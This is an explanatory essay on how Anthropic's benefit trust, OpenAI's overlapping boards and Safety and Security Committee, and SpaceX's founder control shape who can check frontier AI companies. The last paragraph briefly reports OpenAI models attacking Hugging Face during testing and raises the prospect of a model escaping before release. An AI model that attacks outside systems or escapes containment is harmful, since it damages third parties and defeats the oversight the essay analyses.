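Four of the trust's five seats were filled in late October 2026. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) lists the members as Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs, who joined on October 21. The fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

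The trust had three members between Cuéllar's departure and Stubbs's arrival. The charter in force before Anthropic's listing let the trust choose four of the company's seven directors, so two trustees could have made those choices if the trust decided by simple majority. With four or five trustees, a simple majority is three. Under the structure Anthropic adopted for its listing, those three would also need the nominating committee's consent to complete a majority of the board.

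It is uncertain whether a simple majority is enough. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it wrote that trustees would elect their successors by vote, but gave no threshold. The trust agreement was still secret in early October 2026, when the pseudonymous blogger loops, in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), called on the company to publish it. Two weeks later, a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), criticised the same secrecy. A quorum rule could also lower the number of votes needed. If three of four trustees can hold a meeting and a majority of those present decides, two votes are still enough.

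Stubbs's appointment probably made the trust harder to control but easier to block. Suppose each trustee independently has a 20% chance of falling under a particular person's control, and decisions need a majority of all trustees. The chance that this person controls a majority drops from 10.4% with three trustees to 2.7% with four. But two trustees out of four can block any decision, and the chance that this person controls at least two is 18%. A trust that cannot make decisions cannot replace a director, which helps anyone who wants to keep the current board. Filling the fifth seat would bring both risks to about 6%.

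Existing trustees choose new ones, though Anthropic says it is consulted. Trustees serve one-year terms, so a majority who disliked a colleague's views might only have to wait for that colleague's term to end to replace them. Anthropic's board chose the original five trustees in 2023, and only Shah remains. Paul Christiano, another of the five, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but Cuéllar went on to a senior job there, and a trustee hoping to do the same would have a reason not to annoy management.

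### Overriding or outlasting the trust

A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust without its trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a "failsafe" for an experimental design, and said in 2023 that the required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. Morley and colleagues, who helped design the trust, describe two other ways to amend it. The trustees can agree on a change with the stockholders. The trustees could also agree on one with the directors until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board.

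The current threshold for an override is unclear. An online database entry on the trust describes two routes before November 2025, one involving 75% of certain voting shares and the other involving majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock. *Anthropic's corporate structure* found no override in the charter of September 2026 and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement.

How hard it is to override the trust also depends on whether the founders' Class F votes count. If they do, the founders would need about half of the other votes at a 75% threshold and about 70% at an 85% threshold, and nobody could override the trust without the founders in either case. If Class F votes do not count, a few very large investors might be able to override the trust on their own. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised this danger before the listing. It also points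 out that the company and long-standing groups of stockholders can enforce the trust agreement. The trust exists to balance their financial interests, and the public has no comparable right of enforcement.

Founder control can end, but perhaps not for a long time. A founder leaves Founder LLC by quitting Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, but successors can take founders' places. If fewer than three eligible members remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Class A holders would then choose three directors alone, and the trust would keep its appointment rights.

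The board would also become staggered, with directors in three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL. If each group contained one of the three seats that Class A holders elect, a new majority of investors would need three annual elections to fill them all, and would still have only three of the seven votes. This would protect directors from a sudden change of ownership, but it could weaken the trust, because Delaware's default rule for staggered boards allows removal only for cause. Unless the charter still lets the trust remove its own directors without cause, trustees who lost confidence in one might have to wait up to three years to replace that director.

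### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's argument for the trust is based on externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. Customers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but members of the public harmed by its AI usually cannot. Ordinary directors answer only to stockholders, so Anthropic created the trust as a stockholder that would balance the public's interests with stockholders' interests. It expected the trust to concentrate on extreme events, such as catastrophic risks from future models, and to stay out of daily business. Anthropic defended founder control in its offering documents by arguing that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

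Some critics say public investors have too little power, and others say the trust does. Both can be right, because the founders hold much of the power that investors lack. Anthropic warned investors that the arrangement could discourage takeovers and make directors harder to remove, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The company also counts as a controlled company, exempt from most independence rules, because the trust can elect a majority of the board.

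Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power*, asks who can say no when safety and profit conflict. Under the published terms, the trust can do so only with the support of the seventh director or of a founder or investor director. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes expensive (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Until then, a cooperative board is weak evidence that the structure works, because the trust and the founders may have had nothing serious to disagree about.

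### OpenAI's overlapping boards

The OpenAI Foundation's board appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them. This power is stronger in principle than the Anthropic trust's, because it covers every seat and doesn't require a committee's consent. But the Foundation would largely be supervising itself, since all nine of the Group's directors also sit on the Foundation's eleven-member board.

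Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board, matter most when the Group's board is closely divided. If they side with a minority of four on the Group's board, the six of them form a majority on the Foundation's board. If a simple majority is enough to replace directors, those six could not only object to a release but also remove the other five directors from the Group's board and appoint new ones.

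A two-thirds rule for removal would make this power almost useless. The Foundation would need eight votes, so even with Kolter and Christiano in favour, six would have to come from the Group's own directors. Those six directors would already be a majority of the Group's board and could stop the release there without removing anyone.

The threshold would also determine how secure Sam Altman is as chief executive. Under the bylaw reported from Musk's lawsuit, three allies among the Group's eight nonemployee directors could block his dismissal. Altman and those three have four of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board. The other seven directors could replace the allies by simple majority, and the new directors could then dismiss Altman, but a two-thirds requirement would leave the seven one vote short.

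OpenAI Foundation directors who also sit on the Group's board know what the company is doing, whereas a separate board might depend on summaries from managers. But these directors may find it hard to judge a decision they have just helped to make. Altman, who runs the company, also votes on both boards, including the one that supervises it.

The Foundation has no stockholders or outside trust to elect its directors. Under the nonprofit's original bylaws, the directors elected one another. If they still do, the main outside check on them is the state. OpenAI restructured in October 2025 under the memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general and a statement of no objection from Delaware's, which set similar conditions. These agreements preserve the Foundation's power to appoint the Group's directors and keep the Safety and Security Committee within the Foundation.

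An attorney general can go to court if a charity's directors neglect its purpose, which makes OpenAI's arrangement easier for the public to enforce than Anthropic's. But attorneys general do not attend board meetings, so they may learn about a dangerous release only after it happens. Future attorneys general may also care less about the agreements.

### SpaceX and founder control

Musk's Class B shares let him elect at least five of SpaceX's nine directors, and would let him elect at least eight if the board grew to fifteen. He also controls the vote on the remaining seats, so adding directors would not give anyone else a say in who sits on the board.

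Musk also has unusual protection from sitting directors. At most companies, a majority of the board can dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's board did to Altman in 2023, even if the chief executive chose every director. At SpaceX, that power belongs to the Class B holders, so all eight of the other directors could lose confidence in Musk and still be unable to dismiss him.

The directors could still vote against a transaction, insist on a record of their objections or resign publicly. But these checks work mainly by embarrassing Musk or slowing a deal down, and he could respond by replacing the directors.

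Defenders of such control usually argue that it lets a founder pursue long-term projects without interference from impatient investors. The Straits Times acknowledges that some visionary chief executives have created enormous value, but adds that others ignored their investors at a cost. Its example is Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had tried to raise them. Meta has fifteen directors, but Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so the board's size did little to help those shareholders.

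### Supermajorities and staggered terms

A supermajority requirement is safer when it protects a rule than when it protects a person. If a company requires two thirds of its directors to weaken the safety committee's powers, but only a simple majority to dismiss the chief executive, a bare majority cannot weaken the committee but can still dismiss a chief executive who misled the board. OpenAI Group's bylaw reportedly protects the chief executive instead, which guards against a sudden revolt but lets a few loyal directors keep a bad chief executive in office.

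Even a well-chosen supermajority requirement fails if someone can bypass it. A person who can appoint new directors does not have to persuade the existing ones, and a controlling founder can supply as many votes as the rule requires. Anthropic's failsafe has a related weakness, because it protects the trust much less when a few stockholders hold most of the votes that count than when stockholders are numerous and divided.

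Staggered terms slow down anyone who wants to replace a board by winning elections. If three of nine directors face election each year, a challenger who wins every contest has three seats after the first election and six after the second. The delay depends on the terms, not the number of seats, so it protects a small board as much as a large one. Liquid Audio's board was staggered, so MM Companies could win only two of its five seats in 2002.

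Staggered terms can fail if incumbents resign or someone adds seats, and both were dangers in that contest. A company that uses them therefore also needs a limit on new seats and a rule for filling vacancies that does not favour whoever gains from the vacancies.

Staggered terms protect captured directors as well as honest ones. If investors or a trust discover that the board has been covering for the chief executive, they may need more than a year to change its majority. A frontier AI company can train and release several models in that time. One remedy is to let an independent appointer remove its own directors at any time, while staggering the seats that public investors elect. But anyone who captured the appointer could then replace its directors at once.

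### Deadlines for filling vacancies

One empty seat left Anthropic's trust without the board majority it was entitled to. Jay Kreps, a director elected by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* reports that his seat was still vacant on October 7. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by preferred stockholders (the two Amodeis and Yasmin Razavi). Under the charter then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless the vote involved a personal conflict. Until the trust filled the seat, he could therefore win a vote with the support of only two other directors.

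A deadline would have limited that period. Deciding what should happen after the deadline is harder. If the remaining directors may then fill the seat, those who expect to choose the replacement have a reason to obstruct the original appointer. Delaware's default rule avoids this problem by letting the other directors elected by the same class of stock fill the vacancy, so the trust's three directors would choose the fourth. Anthropic's charter may provide otherwise. The nominating committee's consent is another possible obstacle, because the board could remain at six if the committee rejected every nominee.

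A company could give everyone a reason to fill an empty seat on time by suspending the chief executive's tie-breaking vote until it is filled, or by letting an outside body choose from the trust's nominees after 60 days. Either rule would protect the side that is short of a director without entrenching anyone. But a deadline can force a poor choice. If OpenAI's deadlocked directors had faced one in 2023, they might have settled on a compromise candidate whom nobody trusted.

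Trustees also need a deadline for filling vacancies among themselves. Two of Anthropic's five trustee seats were empty until October 21, which gave each of the three remaining trustees more power, and they also decided when to fill the empty seats.

### Separate appointers

If several parties each appoint some of the directors, a person who captures one of those parties does not automatically gain a majority. But a captor also has more targets, and the arithmetic can be surprisingly unfavourable.

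Consistent with the earlier appointer model, this example assumes a 10% risk of capture for each appointer and 20% for each director whom a captor still has to win over separately. On a board of seven with a single appointer, the risk of a captured majority is 13.0%. If two appointers choose three directors each and the seventh is independent of both, the risk is slightly higher, at 14.3%, because someone who captures either appointer has three votes and needs only one of the other four directors.

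The result reverses if directors are harder to win over. If each director has a 5% chance of being won over, the risk is 10.0% with one appointer and 4.4% with two. Separate appointers therefore work best when they choose directors who will not easily follow anyone, including the body that appointed them.

They also have to be separate in practice. Anthropic consults on the choice of trustees, and its founders will probably control the committee that must approve the seventh director, so the founders may have some influence on both sides of the board. The arrangement also entrenches both the founders and the trustees, since public investors cannot outvote either group on the seats it controls.

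The other risk is deadlock. Directors who see themselves as delegates of the trust or the founders may vote in two blocs of three, leaving the seventh director to decide every important question. The board would then depend on one person as much as a board with a very powerful chair does. A long fixed term and independent staff would make the seventh director harder to pressure.

### A committee that can halt a release

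OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release directly, which is faster than appointing or removing directors. Anthropic's trust has no published equivalent, although the Wall Street Journal's article in Bilanz describes it as able to block important decisions. The provisions Anthropic announced in 2023 only require the company to notify the trust of certain actions, which under the later charter include transferring a sufficiently capable model. Trustees who objected would then have to persuade directors or replace them.

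A committee that can halt a release protects the public from a rushed one even when most of the board is undecided. But a committee that was too cautious, or controlled by someone who wanted to help a competitor, could keep a useful model off the market. The full board should be able to end a halt, but preferably only after hearing the committee's evidence and recording its own reasons.

If the committee fails, the most likely cause is too little information or independence. The Group's board cannot replace the committee's members, because the committee belongs to the Foundation. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board. If they can change the committee's membership by an ordinary vote, they could remove members who halt too many releases. The committee would be safer if removing a member required the consent of the other two directors or advance notice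 to the attorneys general.

A committee that only reviews planned releases may also act too late, because a model can cause harm before its release. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while being tested. The committee might first hear about such a model after it has escaped. To prevent this, it would need authority over dangerous tests and internal use, and staff who can report to it without the chief executive's permission.
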